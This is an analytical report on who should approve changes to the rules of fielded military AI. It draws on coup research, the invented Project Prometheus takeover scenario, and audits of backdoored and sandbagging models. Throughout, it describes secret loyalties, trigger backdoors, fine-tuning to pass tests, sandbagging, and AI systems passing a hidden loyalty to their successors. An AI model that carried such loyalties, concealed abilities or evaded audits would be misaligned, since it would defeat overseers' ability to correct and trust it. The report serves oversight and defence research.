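# Approval requirements for changing the rules and values embedded in military AI

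## What it means to change a military AI's rules

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance footage, plan operations and steer uncrewed aircraft and boats. Some of these systems rest on general-purpose models from private companies, and the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes how militaries can license and customise such models. Every military AI system has rules about what it will do, what it will refuse and whose orders it accepts. People can alter those rules after the armed forces have approved the system and put it into service. A rule change is any alteration to what a fielded AI system will do, refuse or obey, whether through instructions, a written specification, further training or the software around the model. The question is who should have the authority to make such a change, and whether that should include the people who may put a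 system into service.

In a hypothetical case, a country's defence ministry approves a group of armed drones for use abroad. The model that flies them refuses to operate inside the country's own borders, and the officials who sign the approval have watched it refuse in tests. Some weeks later, the drones receive an update and no longer refuse. Nobody makes a new deployment decision, because the ministry's records still list the same drones under the same name, and the same unit flies them. Such hardware is plausible. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, the Pentagon has offered a $100 million prize challenge for autonomous drone swarms that take spoken commands.

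### Where the rules reside

The update could have removed the refusal in several ways, because a military AI system keeps its rules in several places at once.

The system instructions, also called a system prompt, are the easiest to reach. They are standing text that the surrounding software gives the model before any user's request. If the entire rule is one sentence there forbidding missions within national borders, deleting that sentence removes the rule. How much this text can change a model's behavior depends on the model's training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company, which makes ChatGPT, sorts its models' rules into defaults, which developers or users can override by instruction, and hard rules, which they cannot. If the drones' builder made the refusal of missions at home a default, an officer with access to the instructions could switch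 it off in an afternoon.

Mission settings are ordinary data in the software around the model, such as the classes of object the drones may attack and the lines on the map they may not cross. The drone maker DJI used this kind of data to block its civilian drones from restricted areas. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) dates the first of these digital fences, around airports, to 2013. In January 2025, DJI (2025) announced an update to its US flight apps that turned no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones" for most of its consumer and business drones. The apps now warn pilots instead of blocking them, and DJI did not have to retrain anything to make the change. A military unit could make the same kind of edit without announcing it, as DJI did.

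A model's trained refusals are stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, changes those weights. New weights can reach a machine in the field quickly. The US Navy's underwater drones use AI models to tell explosives from fish traps, and the shipping news site gCaptain reports that the Navy now sends them new models remotely whenever they surface. An update that once took six months now takes less than a week. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office behind the project, explains on its product page *Arize Ai — AMMO* that crews need retrained models quickly because adversaries and missions change. These models recognise objects and probably have no trained refusals, but the same channel could deliver a model whose refusals someone had trained away. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled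 Coups*, a study of how small groups could use AI to seize power, point out that a fine-tuning update to a widely deployed system could remove its guardrails (its trained refusals and the filters around it) or give it a hidden loyalty.

Those filters are separate programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. Who controls them depends on the contract, and two American suppliers have agreed to different terms. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software and itself runs and updates the programs that check for forbidden uses. (The US Defense Department has called itself the Department of War since late 2025.) Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). eWeek's *Google’s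 New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* adds that Google has no veto over lawful operational decisions. OpenAI's arrangement depends on its models running in the cloud, and the company does not put them on devices in the field. Drones that carry their own model and must work without a radio link would also carry their filters, and whoever loads the drones' software could change both the model and the filters.

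An update may also replace the model and leave every setting alone. *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports a test on 24 February 2026 of the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed combat aircraft that Anduril builds for the US Air Force. The aircraft flew one part of a flight under Shield AI's software and another under Anduril's own. The Air Force wants vendors to be interchangeable, and its article *Air Force validates open architecture* presents a government-owned software architecture as the means to "break vendor lock". The test was of flying software, and nothing suggests that either program had a refusal like the invented drones'. Still, a swap of this kind replaces every trained rule at once, including any that nobody wrote down.

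| Where the rule resides | Who can usually change it | How fast | How visible the change is | How easily reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Whoever runs the software around the model | Minutes | Low; most users never see the text | Very easily, if someone kept the old text |
| Mission settings | Planners and operators in the unit | Minutes to hours | High within the unit, low to the officials who approved the system | Easily |
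| Model specification | The developer's staff | Days to edit, with no effect before retraining | High if the developer publishes it | Easily on paper; behaviour needs new training or the old weights |
| Weights | The developer, or anyone else who holds the weights and can train them | Days to weeks | Low; behaviour may differ only in rare situations | Easily, if the old weights survive and the machines are within reach |
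| External filters | Supplier or military, depending on the contract and the host | Minutes to days | Low, until a request that the filter used to block goes through | Easily |
| Whole model | The military's programme office, with a supplier | Seconds if already on board, otherwise weeks | High as an event, low as to which rules went with it | Easily, if the old model is still installed |

These are typical values, and a military could restrict changes to any of the layers. Reversal means restoring the earlier file, which does not undo anything the drones did in the meantime.

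### How a specification becomes behaviour

A model specification is a document stating how a model should behave, which its developer trains it to follow. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* describes one way to do this. The company starts with a model trained only to be helpful, adds the relevant passages of its safety specification to the system instructions, and has the model reason about those passages as it answers requests. It then deletes the passages from the record and trains the model on the resulting pairs of requests and answers. This training changes the model's weights so that it learns to apply the rules without being given the text.

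Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its specification a constitution. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes using it at several stages of training. Claude uses the constitution to produce much of the training data, including conversations, answers and rankings of possible answers.

Once training ends, the developer copies the weights to wherever the model will run, and editing the specification doesn't change them. If the drones' builder deleted the sentence about home soil from its specification tomorrow, the drones would keep refusing until someone trained a model on the revised text and loaded it. Some operators may also include the specification in the model's system instructions, in which case an edit works as soon as they load the new text. Otherwise the specification is what OpenAI calls "an interface, not an implementation", and the company accepts that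 training may lag behind it.

OpenAI has measured how closely its models follow its written specification. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, put 596 test prompts to six models and had a model grade the answers against the specification. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts are simple everyday ones and were not weighted by importance. They also expect older models to score somewhat worse because OpenAI has revised the specification since training them. This last point is relevant to the drones because revising the document did not change the older models' weights.

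The opposite mismatch, in which someone fine-tunes the weights but leaves the document unchanged, is worse for anyone overseeing the drones. An inspector who read the specification after the update would still find the ban on domestic operations, even if the drones no longer followed it.

A written refusal can also look more permanent than it is. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate grabs for power, even when Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse to shoot at peaceful protesters. This rule is similar to the drones' home refusal and rests on the same idea, that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate. But the rule applies to requests made to a model that Anthropic has already trained, so it cannot stop the company from training the next one differently. Askell and colleagues expect to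 revise the document, and they acknowledge that some of Anthropic's specialised models do not fully fit it. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, observes that the document does not settle who has to approve such revisions. OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose a change to its own specification, and that a broad group drawn from different departments approves the final text. In both cases, any approval procedure is internal to a private company.

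### Deployment approval and modification approval

Deployment approval is permission to put a system into operational use. For example, US policy requires three top officials to sign off before the military fields certain autonomous weapons. Modification approval is permission to change a system's rules, and a different person or body holds it. A commander who may send drones abroad therefore does not automatically have the right to change the rules on which orders the drones reject.

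Deployment approval may be worth little without approval of later changes. The drones' behaviour can be written as a function *B*(*i*, *m*, *w*, *f*) of their system instructions, mission settings, weights and filters. (The specification is not listed because it acts only through *w*, or through *i* where an operator gives it to the model as instructions. Replacing the whole model changes *w* and probably the rest.) When the ministry tested the drones, it learned something about *B*(*i*₀, *m*₀, *w*₀, *f*₀), their behaviour under the combination installed that day. If its approval names that combination, a new value for any of the four falls outside the approval, and somebody has to decide what to do about it. If the approval names only "the drone group", it also covers every later combination, so the officials have in effect approved whatever anyone with access will ever load. Their approval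 then remains valid after a change, even though the tests behind it were of a different combination.

Approving a system by name also makes silent changes easy. A silent change is a rule change made without the knowledge of those who approved or oversee the system. It need not involve a plot, since the technicians who loaded the update may have had no duty to tell the ministry.

Tying approval to exact contents requires a list of what is installed in each layer and a way to check it, such as fingerprints, which are short codes computed from files that show whether a file has changed. A Navy team that retrains its mine detector every week makes a rule change each time, because retraining alters what the machine will treat as a mine, but the team cannot wait for a minister every week. The department's leadership is also pressing for speed. In its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January, the Department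 of War (2026) asks for the latest models within 30 days of their public release and for rapid updates at every level of command. It holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and it sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement that does not come from statute.

An approval process that treated every update alike would probably not last long under that pressure. A better process would let an update that adds a mine detector through quickly and send one that removes a refusal to someone senior. But sorting updates this way requires knowing what a new set of weights does, and nobody can tell that by inspecting the file.

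### Who makes the change

Suppose the head of government ordered the update openly and in writing. Every technician involved knows what it does, so an investigator would have nothing to uncover. The order may well be lawful, perhaps because the drones are needed to find people stranded on rooftops by floods. The dispute is over whether one superior's order should be enough. Davidson and colleagues worry about singular loyalty, a system's open obedience to one leader above law or institution. They think a head of state might obtain it just by insisting, as commander-in-chief, that military systems obey his or her orders.

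Suppose instead that an engineer at the supplier removed the refusal and described the update as a navigation fix. The drones might now have a secret loyalty, meaning that they covertly obey someone their overseers do not know about. An approval requirement does little on its own here because the engineer will not seek approval, so somebody has to be able to notice the change. Davidson and colleagues see the greatest danger in the leaders of AI companies, who have the most power over how their systems are developed. The researchers suggest giving the specification, training data and training to different teams, so that nobody who wants to plant a loyalty controls every stage.

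A foreign intelligence service could also break in and alter a military AI's files. Rules about who may approve a change would not deter intruders, who act without authority anyway. Defence against them is mostly a matter of computer security, but approval records help a little. If every legitimate change leaves a record, a change without one is a sign of tampering.

These three cases can overlap. A head of government can order technicians to make the change and keep it secret, and a foreign intelligence service can recruit the engineer. A check that works against only one case is therefore easy to get around.

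### Loosening and tightening

A change loosens a limit if it removes the home refusal, adds a class of target, moves a boundary outward or lengthens the list of people whose orders the drones accept. Changes in the other direction tighten a limit, and there is a decent case for making them much easier to make. If the ministry finds that the drones mistake ambulances for army trucks, it should be able to narrow the target list that same night without waiting for a committee. A mistaken tightening usually loses a mission, while a mistaken loosening can put armed drones over a city where nobody agreed to send them. The official push in the United States is currently towards loosening, as the Department of War wants models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications.

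Tightening the rules can also be dangerous, though. Soldiers who count on the drones for cover can die if the drones refuse an order. Tightening can even help a coup. Davidson and colleagues note that many of the ways to gain control of military AI would also work to keep it from opposing a takeover. An update that makes the drones refuse the chief of staff's orders, or refuse to leave their base for one particular week, would count as a tightening because it only adds refusals. A change that moves the drones from the ministry's command to the president's office is harder to classify, since the number of people they obey may stay the same. It seems safer to treat any change in whom a system obeys as a loosening, and to let an emergency tightening lapse unless someone else confirms it.

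A limit can also loosen without any change to the model's files. If the drones' rule is to fly wherever the law permits, a decree can let them fly over the home country as soon as someone tells the model about it. OpenAI tried to close this gap in its contract, which it says refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stand today, so that later changes would not widen what the military may do with its models.

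## How coup research treats hidden retraining and rule changes

Much of the case for closely guarding rule changes comes from research on coups, which starts with ordinary soldiers. Someone who wants to seize a country by force has to persuade other people to do it. A general needs battalions that will follow orders, and a president who wants to stay past the end of a term needs officers and officials who will go along, some of whom may refuse.

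Davidson and colleagues argued in April 2025 that established democracies rarely see military coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots and drones that fully replaced soldiers would have no such loyalty unless somebody built it in. Whoever controlled enough of them could stage a coup without human supporters. A fairly small part of the armed forces could be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while everyone else stayed in barracks. The argument concerns AI well beyond anything that existed then, able to outdo the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design. They noted that many researchers thought such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

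A coup plotter has to win over soldiers unit by unit, but someone who can edit the rule against the hypothetical drones operating at home can remove that restriction from the whole force at once.

### How few soldiers a coup can take

Davidson and colleagues take three examples of successful coups by small forces from a 2020 book by Erica De Bruin, a political scientist who studies coups. In Gabon, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba. Sixty deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson and colleagues date the Gabonese coup to 1963, but it happened in February 1964, and French troops restored M'Ba within about two days. Gabon is therefore an odd example of a successful coup, though it still shows how few soldiers it can take to capture a president. The list also omits failed attempts by similarly small groups,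 so it can't be used to estimate a small force's chances of success.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why thousands of armed people would let sixty others take over. On Singh's account, officers mostly want to avoid shooting their own countrymen and to end up on the winning side, so each one acts on a guess about what the others will do. Plotters try to change that guess. They capture the radio station and announce, in terms modest enough to believe, that the senior generals are with them. When nobody contradicts the broadcast, it becomes more credible. Sometimes the plotters just call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone in the room has already agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects. Two thirds of an army could stop a tenth of it if they knew they all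 opposed the coup, but in the first hours they may have no safe way to find out.

The interview's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that a coup would be harder if the AI systems in a force were as varied as people are. Davidson replied that a plotter could succeed if 10% of the systems were secretly loyal and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A requirement that AI systems do nothing in a political crisis is therefore one of the stricter rules that can help a coup, even if a ministry adds it for good reasons.

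People have also slowed leaders in democracies by refusing orders, with mixed results. In 1973, two senior officials at the US Justice Department left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and a third official then dismissed him. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, says in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that various commanders refused orders and that this probably prevented something worse. The effect of their refusal is hard to separate from that of the legislators' vote to end martial law within hours. Some soldiers did enter the building, but the commanders could weigh an order against the law when they received it. If the force outside the assembly had been the invented drones,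 after their update, only the person giving the order could have done that.

### Three risk factors and four routes

Davidson and colleagues name three features of advanced AI that would make coups easier: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. Exclusive access means that a handful of people can use AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. It also makes the other two easier to achieve. A president with the best AI adviser in the country could ask it how to push obedient drones through procurement, and which systems already in service would go along with a coup. A company head with openly obedient AI engineers could order them to build a secret loyalty into the next model.

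They then describe four routes to a coup using military AI.

| Route | Who might take it | Needs AI forces already in service? | Where a rule change could come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | A head of state or senior officer | Yes | Someone openly makes the systems put one person's orders first |
| Secret loyalty | Most likely the head of an AI project | Yes | An insider trains in a hidden allegiance |
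| Hacking | Anyone with far better hacking AI than the defenders | Yes | An intruder takes control of some systems and disables others |
| Rapid, secret build-out | A head of state, senior officer or company head | No | None in the armed forces, since the weapons are new |

In the scenario for the flawed command structure, a country in a tense rivalry buys robots to replace soldiers, and its head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first, so in some situations the robots obey an illegal order. The fault is present when the ministry approves the robots, and nobody changes them after delivery, so a check on later modifications would never apply.

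Davidson described an even simpler version to AXRP. Military drones have never checked whether an order is legal before following it, and a president could argue that robot soldiers should work the same way. Requiring approval for modifications protects only the limits already built into a system, so it would not help if the drones had never refused to fly missions at home.

Where a limit does exist, a plotter might get around it without changing its wording. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest a rule similar to the one for the invented drones, under which fully autonomous weapons could operate at home only against foreign invaders or AI systems. In a footnote on how easy AI systems are to fool, they also mention that someone could fine-tune a system on false claims. Together, these points suggest that a plotter could leave the drones' rule intact but train them to believe that the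 crowd outside parliament is a foreign army. That is a rule change because it alters what the drones will do, but an inspector comparing the old and new rules would find no difference.

Some plotters may not need to update the AI. Davidson and colleagues think a military is unlikely to field systems specifically trained to take part in coups. They think it is more likely to field systems with no training on coups either way, which might obey orders to join one. Nobody would know beforehand whether they would obey, and a plotter who could find out would run much less risk. Test results from an approval process could reveal this, which is a reason to be careful about who sees the details.

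A country's own leaders could also hack its military systems. In the scenario, a president and a few senior officials keep the best hacking AI for themselves. When the legislature resists, the president breaks into many military systems at once, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. Davidson and colleagues point out that a break-in on this scale could be feasible because AI from a single project might have designed most of the systems, reusing the same software and flaws. As with a foreign intruder, approval records could at best reveal the tampering.

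In a secret build-out, plotters create a new force instead of using existing ones. In one version, the government moves to break up a company whose AI has automated most of its work, and the chief executive orders the company's robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones. Changing what those robots will build could matter as much as changing a weapon, but a defence ministry's approval process would not cover it because the robots are civilian machines.

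### Project Prometheus

The fullest scenario in the 2025 report combines all three risk factors. In 2030, the US government combines its most advanced AI development into Project Prometheus, led by Dr Nathan Reeves. Once the project has an AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, and an AI adviser that only he can use suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. He gives the order, and each generation of AI builds the loyalty into the next. Outside testers don't detect it because the project is too far ahead of them. The armed forces then field drones, tanks and communication networks that are all loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House.

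Davidson and colleagues explain that a secret loyalty is hardest to plant in the first generation of AI systems, because other AI systems involved in the work might notice and object. Once the AI systems doing the engineering are secretly loyal themselves, they help pass the loyalty to the next generation. The loyalty could then spread across military systems in several ways. The systems might all be copies of one compromised model, different models that the same AI researchers designed, or specialised versions of one model with a loyalty built to survive later fine-tuning and prompting.

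Reeves never alters a system in service. Pentagon officials receive new drones with clean test results and paperwork that appears accurate. An approval requirement that began when the drones entered service would come several generations too late. If the air force later replaced the drones' model with a newer one from Prometheus, that would be a rule change requiring approval, but the only people with the expertise to examine the new model work for Reeves, and their auditing tools may be loyal to him as well. The requirement would help here only if it covered the developer's training process or if the approver had an independent source of comparable AI.

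A scenario like this can show that a series of steps fits together, but not how likely the steps are. Prometheus requires a single national project, a workforce without humans, a loyalty that survives every handover, testers who miss it every time, and a military that fields the results widely. If each of those had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole story would have about a 3% chance (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03), but nobody knows whether 50% is too high or too low. This estimate also excludes other routes to the same end. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but every one of them depended on people, so they provide plenty of evidence about soldiers but almost none about how often a plotter would tamper with machines.

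Filan raised a different doubt in the AXRP interview. He asked whether arms manufacturers, which have always had plenty of weapons, had ever used them to seize power. Davidson knew of no case and offered two reasons. The weapons need soldiers, whom the military trains and who are committed to the rule of law, and several suppliers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle. The second would disappear only if one or very few companies supplied the AI behind everything, as in Prometheus. That depends partly on what governments choose to buy, so it is one of the more avoidable parts of the scenario.

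### When a hidden loyalty would be worth planting

Dave Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, argues that an attacker would find a secret loyalty worth the trouble only if three conditions all hold: the attacker can train in the intended loyalty without side effects that reveal it, the model can hide it, and the model is capable enough, and in the right places, to act on it.

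Banerjee thinks attackers can already do the first, or nearly. Training a model on one topic sometimes changes its behaviour on others. Models that researchers fine-tuned on insecure code, for example, endorsed violence in conversations unrelated to code. An attempt to make Claude favour North Korea's view of nuclear policy might similarly produce a model that favours dictators in general, which users would notice. But early experiments with planted loyalties have not shown this problem.

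Concealment is less certain because overseers can read a model's written reasoning and cut off its private channels. Banerjee compares a closely monitored model to a sleeper agent permanently wired to a brain scanner, though he expects the overseers' advantage to shrink as models get smarter. Drones that fly out of radio contact could not be monitored this way until they came back.

Any one of three abilities would meet the third condition: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, or control over robots and other physical systems. Banerjee expects automated research to come first, because every leading company is racing towards it, and thinks attackers will probably wait for it. An AI that can do research could handle the difficult technical work of planting the loyalty and then pass that loyalty on to its successors, as in Prometheus.

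Armed drones may change that calculation, because they give a planted loyalty physical force to use from the start. A plotter who has them may also need only a simpler kind of tampering. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on tampering with AI models, separates basic backdoors, in which a trigger phrase sets off harmful behaviour, from loyalties that make a model scheme for an attacker without any trigger. It describes basic backdoors as already feasible, but judged that the models of mid-2026 were not yet aware, intelligent or independent enough for the second kind, though they might be soon. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* similarly treats narrow loyalties as feasible and leaves open whether current methods can produce a model that decides for itself when to act. For a plotter with the invented drones, a phrase that switched off the home refusal would be enough. Davidson and colleagues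 thought in April 2025 that secretly planting a loyalty would be very difficult, but that view doesn't cover such triggers, which they don't count as secret loyalties.

Banerjee points out that if an attacker plants a loyalty nine months into a year of training, the last three months may wear it away. The attacker would therefore also have to train the model to resist correction, which might include behaving well whenever a situation looks like a test. Planting the loyalty at the very end of training avoids this problem, but AI companies keep updating their main models after release, so there is seldom a clear end. A weapon's training may well have one. If the ministry freezes its drones' weights for two years after approving them, the last update before the freeze deserves the closest inspection, because it is an excellent time to plant a loyalty. Weekly retraining, which the Navy uses for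 its mine detectors, might wear a loyalty away, but it also gives an insider about fifty chances a year to plant one.

Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than AI that ends up with bad aims by accident, and some of his reasons bear directly on the assumptions behind Prometheus. Even an attacker who uses AI researchers must instruct them in something close to plain language, so overseers can read the instructions. Reeves sends such an order, and the plot succeeds because nobody else sees it or acts on it. One attacker is also unlikely to get into every company, so models from rival companies could check each other's work, but Prometheus has no rivals. Banerjee doesn't rely heavily on this defence because he thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of the rest.

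Banerjee also considers the list of suspects short, with roughly 25 high-priority people, including senior officials and AI company leaders, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 if technical insiders are counted. Testers can check a model for loyalty to each of them by name, and Reeves would be near the top of the list. Catching a culprit also has a lasting benefit, because a company can dismiss that person and retrain the model, while an accidental flaw may come back. His remaining reason, which he says is weaker, is that a method for planting loyalties might also reveal how to find them. These reasons don't rule out the Prometheus scenario, but they mean it depends heavily on how a government organises its AI project, particularly on whether anyone outside can read the director's instructions.

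A reader commenting on Banerjee's post doubted that "loyalty" is the right word, since language models lack a person's continuity, and asked whether it would come from the training or the prompt. The question is fair, but the answer matters less for an approval process, because a change to either can alter whom the drones obey.

### Updates to systems already in service

Davidson and colleagues write far more about how developers first build AI systems than about later updates, which get one paragraph and two footnotes. Technical staff fine-tune models constantly during research, and any of those runs could produce a model that breaks its original specification. They warn about fine-tuning updates to deployed systems for the same reason. As possible defences, they mention logging all fine-tuning and automatically testing each model afterwards, but they concede that someone might fine-tune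 a model to pass the tests. They call for more research.

They never call for separate approval of changes to deployed military systems. They want several people to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, and they recommend fingerprinting a model's weights, but they don't say who may authorise a legitimate change to a weapon in service. They also propose that AI projects seek approval before certain dangerous developments or deployments. A regulator could perhaps extend this requirement to updates, but it applies to the companies, not to an officer who edits a drone's instructions.

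The need for approval of modifications is an inference from their argument, and it seems sound. Suppose the drones will attack only if five officers agree, because nobody should command that much force alone. A technician who can delete that requirement then has more power than any of the five officers, and so does anyone who can give that technician orders. The inference doesn't establish how many changes need approval.

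### Would a leader simply abolish the safeguard?

Davidson and colleagues raise the objection that a president strong enough to stage a coup could presumably also close the office that approves updates. They accept that a leader could remove many of their proposed safeguards on the way to power. They offer several replies, some of which apply to modification approval better than others.

The argument from opportunism is probably the strongest. Many people who would take power if the chance arose might never set out to create that chance. Davidson and colleagues imagine a leader who consults an unrestricted AI, learns that seizing power is the best way to achieve their aims, and receives a deniable plan for doing so. Without that AI, the leader might never have considered a coup. The same could be true of a president who loses an election and finds that military drones will deploy anywhere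 on one person's order. If someone else must sign off on removing the drones' refusal to operate domestically, the president has to recruit an accomplice first. This argument is a guess about psychology, and Davidson and colleagues offer no evidence on how many coup leaders were opportunists, but it doesn't require the safeguard to be unbreakable.

They also argue that a leader will find it harder to justify removing a safeguard if it is cheap to run and people understand its purpose. Conversely, an approval office that takes three weeks to pass an urgent fix would probably give a would-be autocrat a respectable reason to close it, and many loyal officers would agree.

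The reply that others would resist is weaker in this setting. Davidson and colleagues note that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and that people who benefit from shared authority will defend it. But a government can pick another supplier or obtain looser terms, as the US government reportedly did from Google. An office inside the defence ministry would be even easier to remove if it had no basis in law. Forethought observes that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and that the department could rescind it at any point. In the story Davidson tells in the AXRP interview, people object that an obedient robot army would make a coup easy, but the president, who has already punished earlier opponents, pushes it through anyway.

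Davidson and colleagues' last reply is that leaders don't know who will hold power next, so even powerful ones have reason to accept limits that will also bind their rivals. They point to George Washington and most later presidents, who did not seek a third term, and to the US Senate, which has kept the filibuster even though a simple majority could end it. These are reasonable precedents, but the first eventually failed when Franklin Roosevelt won a third term. He then won a fourth, after which the country wrote the limit into its constitution.

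The president could still abolish the office, but other people would see it happen, unlike a quiet edit to the drones' instructions. The warning may come too late to matter, especially if the armed forces already obey one person. But South Korea's legislators needed only a few hours to vote down martial law in 2024, so even a delay that short could help.

The objection also applies only to people with the power to abolish approval requirements. An engineer at a supplier lacks that power and would try to fool the approvers instead. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* makes a similar distinction. It argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, but that hidden ones call for technical defences because their makers design them to escape oversight. An approver who receives the engineer's "navigation fix" needs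 a way to find out what the new weights do.

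## Experiments on whether a changed model can be recognised

If an inspector could reliably work out from the drones' new weights what had changed, the ministry could let updates through and examine them afterwards. An update that removed the home refusal would be found within days and reversed. Researchers have tested how well people and AI systems do this kind of inspection, mostly in contests where one group alters a model and another has to work out how. They call an investigation into whether a model has hidden objectives an alignment audit. So far, auditors miss too much for a ministry to rely on inspecting updates after the fact.

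### Auditing the finished model

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known contest in 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Four teams examined a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the reward model, the automated grader that scores a model's answers during training. Three teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, report that there were 52 flaws and that not every team succeeded despite tens of hours of researchers' time. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one model and four teams. The contest also included no sound models made to look suspicious, so it can't show how often auditors would wrongly accuse a sound model.

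AuditBench, a much larger test, consists of 56 altered models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. These behaviours include inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. At the end of each run, the auditor made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

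Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, success averaged 22.2% across the tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. The auditor was also allowed ten guesses, which is generous because a ministry that received ten accusations would have to investigate them all. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one would probably do better, but people who tamper with models now have stronger tools too.

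In one of the hidden behaviours, the altered model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this through conversation, but with one of the prompt-writing tools it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The drones' home refusal is similar because it matters only on missions inside the border. The ministry knows to test for those missions and can repeat the old test on every new version. It would have much more trouble detecting a behaviour that nobody thought to test, such as obedience to a phrase that only the engineer knows.

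In AuditBench, the tools that used access to a model's weights to read or adjust its internals did worse than the best questioning tools, and on the harder models they tended to do worse than plain conversation. One of them made models report faults they did not have, which led the auditor to follow false leads. By contrast, *AI Integrity* considers questioning from outside inadequate for national security and argues that examining a model's internal workings can often reveal what questioning misses.

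*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK's AI Security Institute in which false accusations were the main problem. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during tests. One team of three or four people prepared five models, of which two sandbagged and three were honest. A second team of similar size had to identify the sandbaggers. It could read the models' answers, question them, look at their internals and compare them with a weaker model known to be honest. After 160 person-hours, it had classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models.

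The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer was enough to bring out the sandbaggers' full abilities, and it exposed the sandbagger they had missed. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than tossing a coin for each. Taylor and colleagues note that one team and so few models can't give reliable error rates. Their contest represents a developer who deliberately tries to fool the examiners, like the engineer with the navigation fix.

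False alarms matter because most updates are harmless. Suppose a unit retrains a system 50 times a year and one of those updates is malicious. An audit that catches 58% of malicious updates would probably catch it. If the audit also wrongly flags 10% of sound updates (an invented figure, since AuditBench contains no sound models on which to measure the false alarm rate), it would raise about five false alarms a year. The officers who investigate them would soon expect each new alarm to be false.

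### Comparing the new version with the old one

A ministry that kept the approved version has an advantage over most of these auditors, because it can compare the two versions and look for what changed. Kocher and colleagues feed the same ordinary web text to a model before and after fine-tuning, and record which words the new version is more likely to produce next. A model fine-tuned on documents about cake baking may give "cake" a slightly higher probability even in the middle of an unrelated article. In a model with planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of them, without anyone having to guess the biases beforehand. This would help an auditor considerably, but about two thirds of the biases would still have to be found.

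Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several such methods on models with backdoors. The best method used the difference between the old and new weights to produce ranked lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that revealed the backdoor was among the first ten. This is a strong result, but the researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an examiner would have to notice it without that help. They also tested only one small model, and they state that no detector can be complete.

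Comparing answers can also reveal differences between commercial releases. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports previously undocumented differences between the preview and stable versions of Google's Gemini. However, comparison can only reveal a difference that some prompt brings out. The same methods missed a planted assumption that the user was a woman, because it hardly ever showed in answers to the 1,000 prompts the researchers used.

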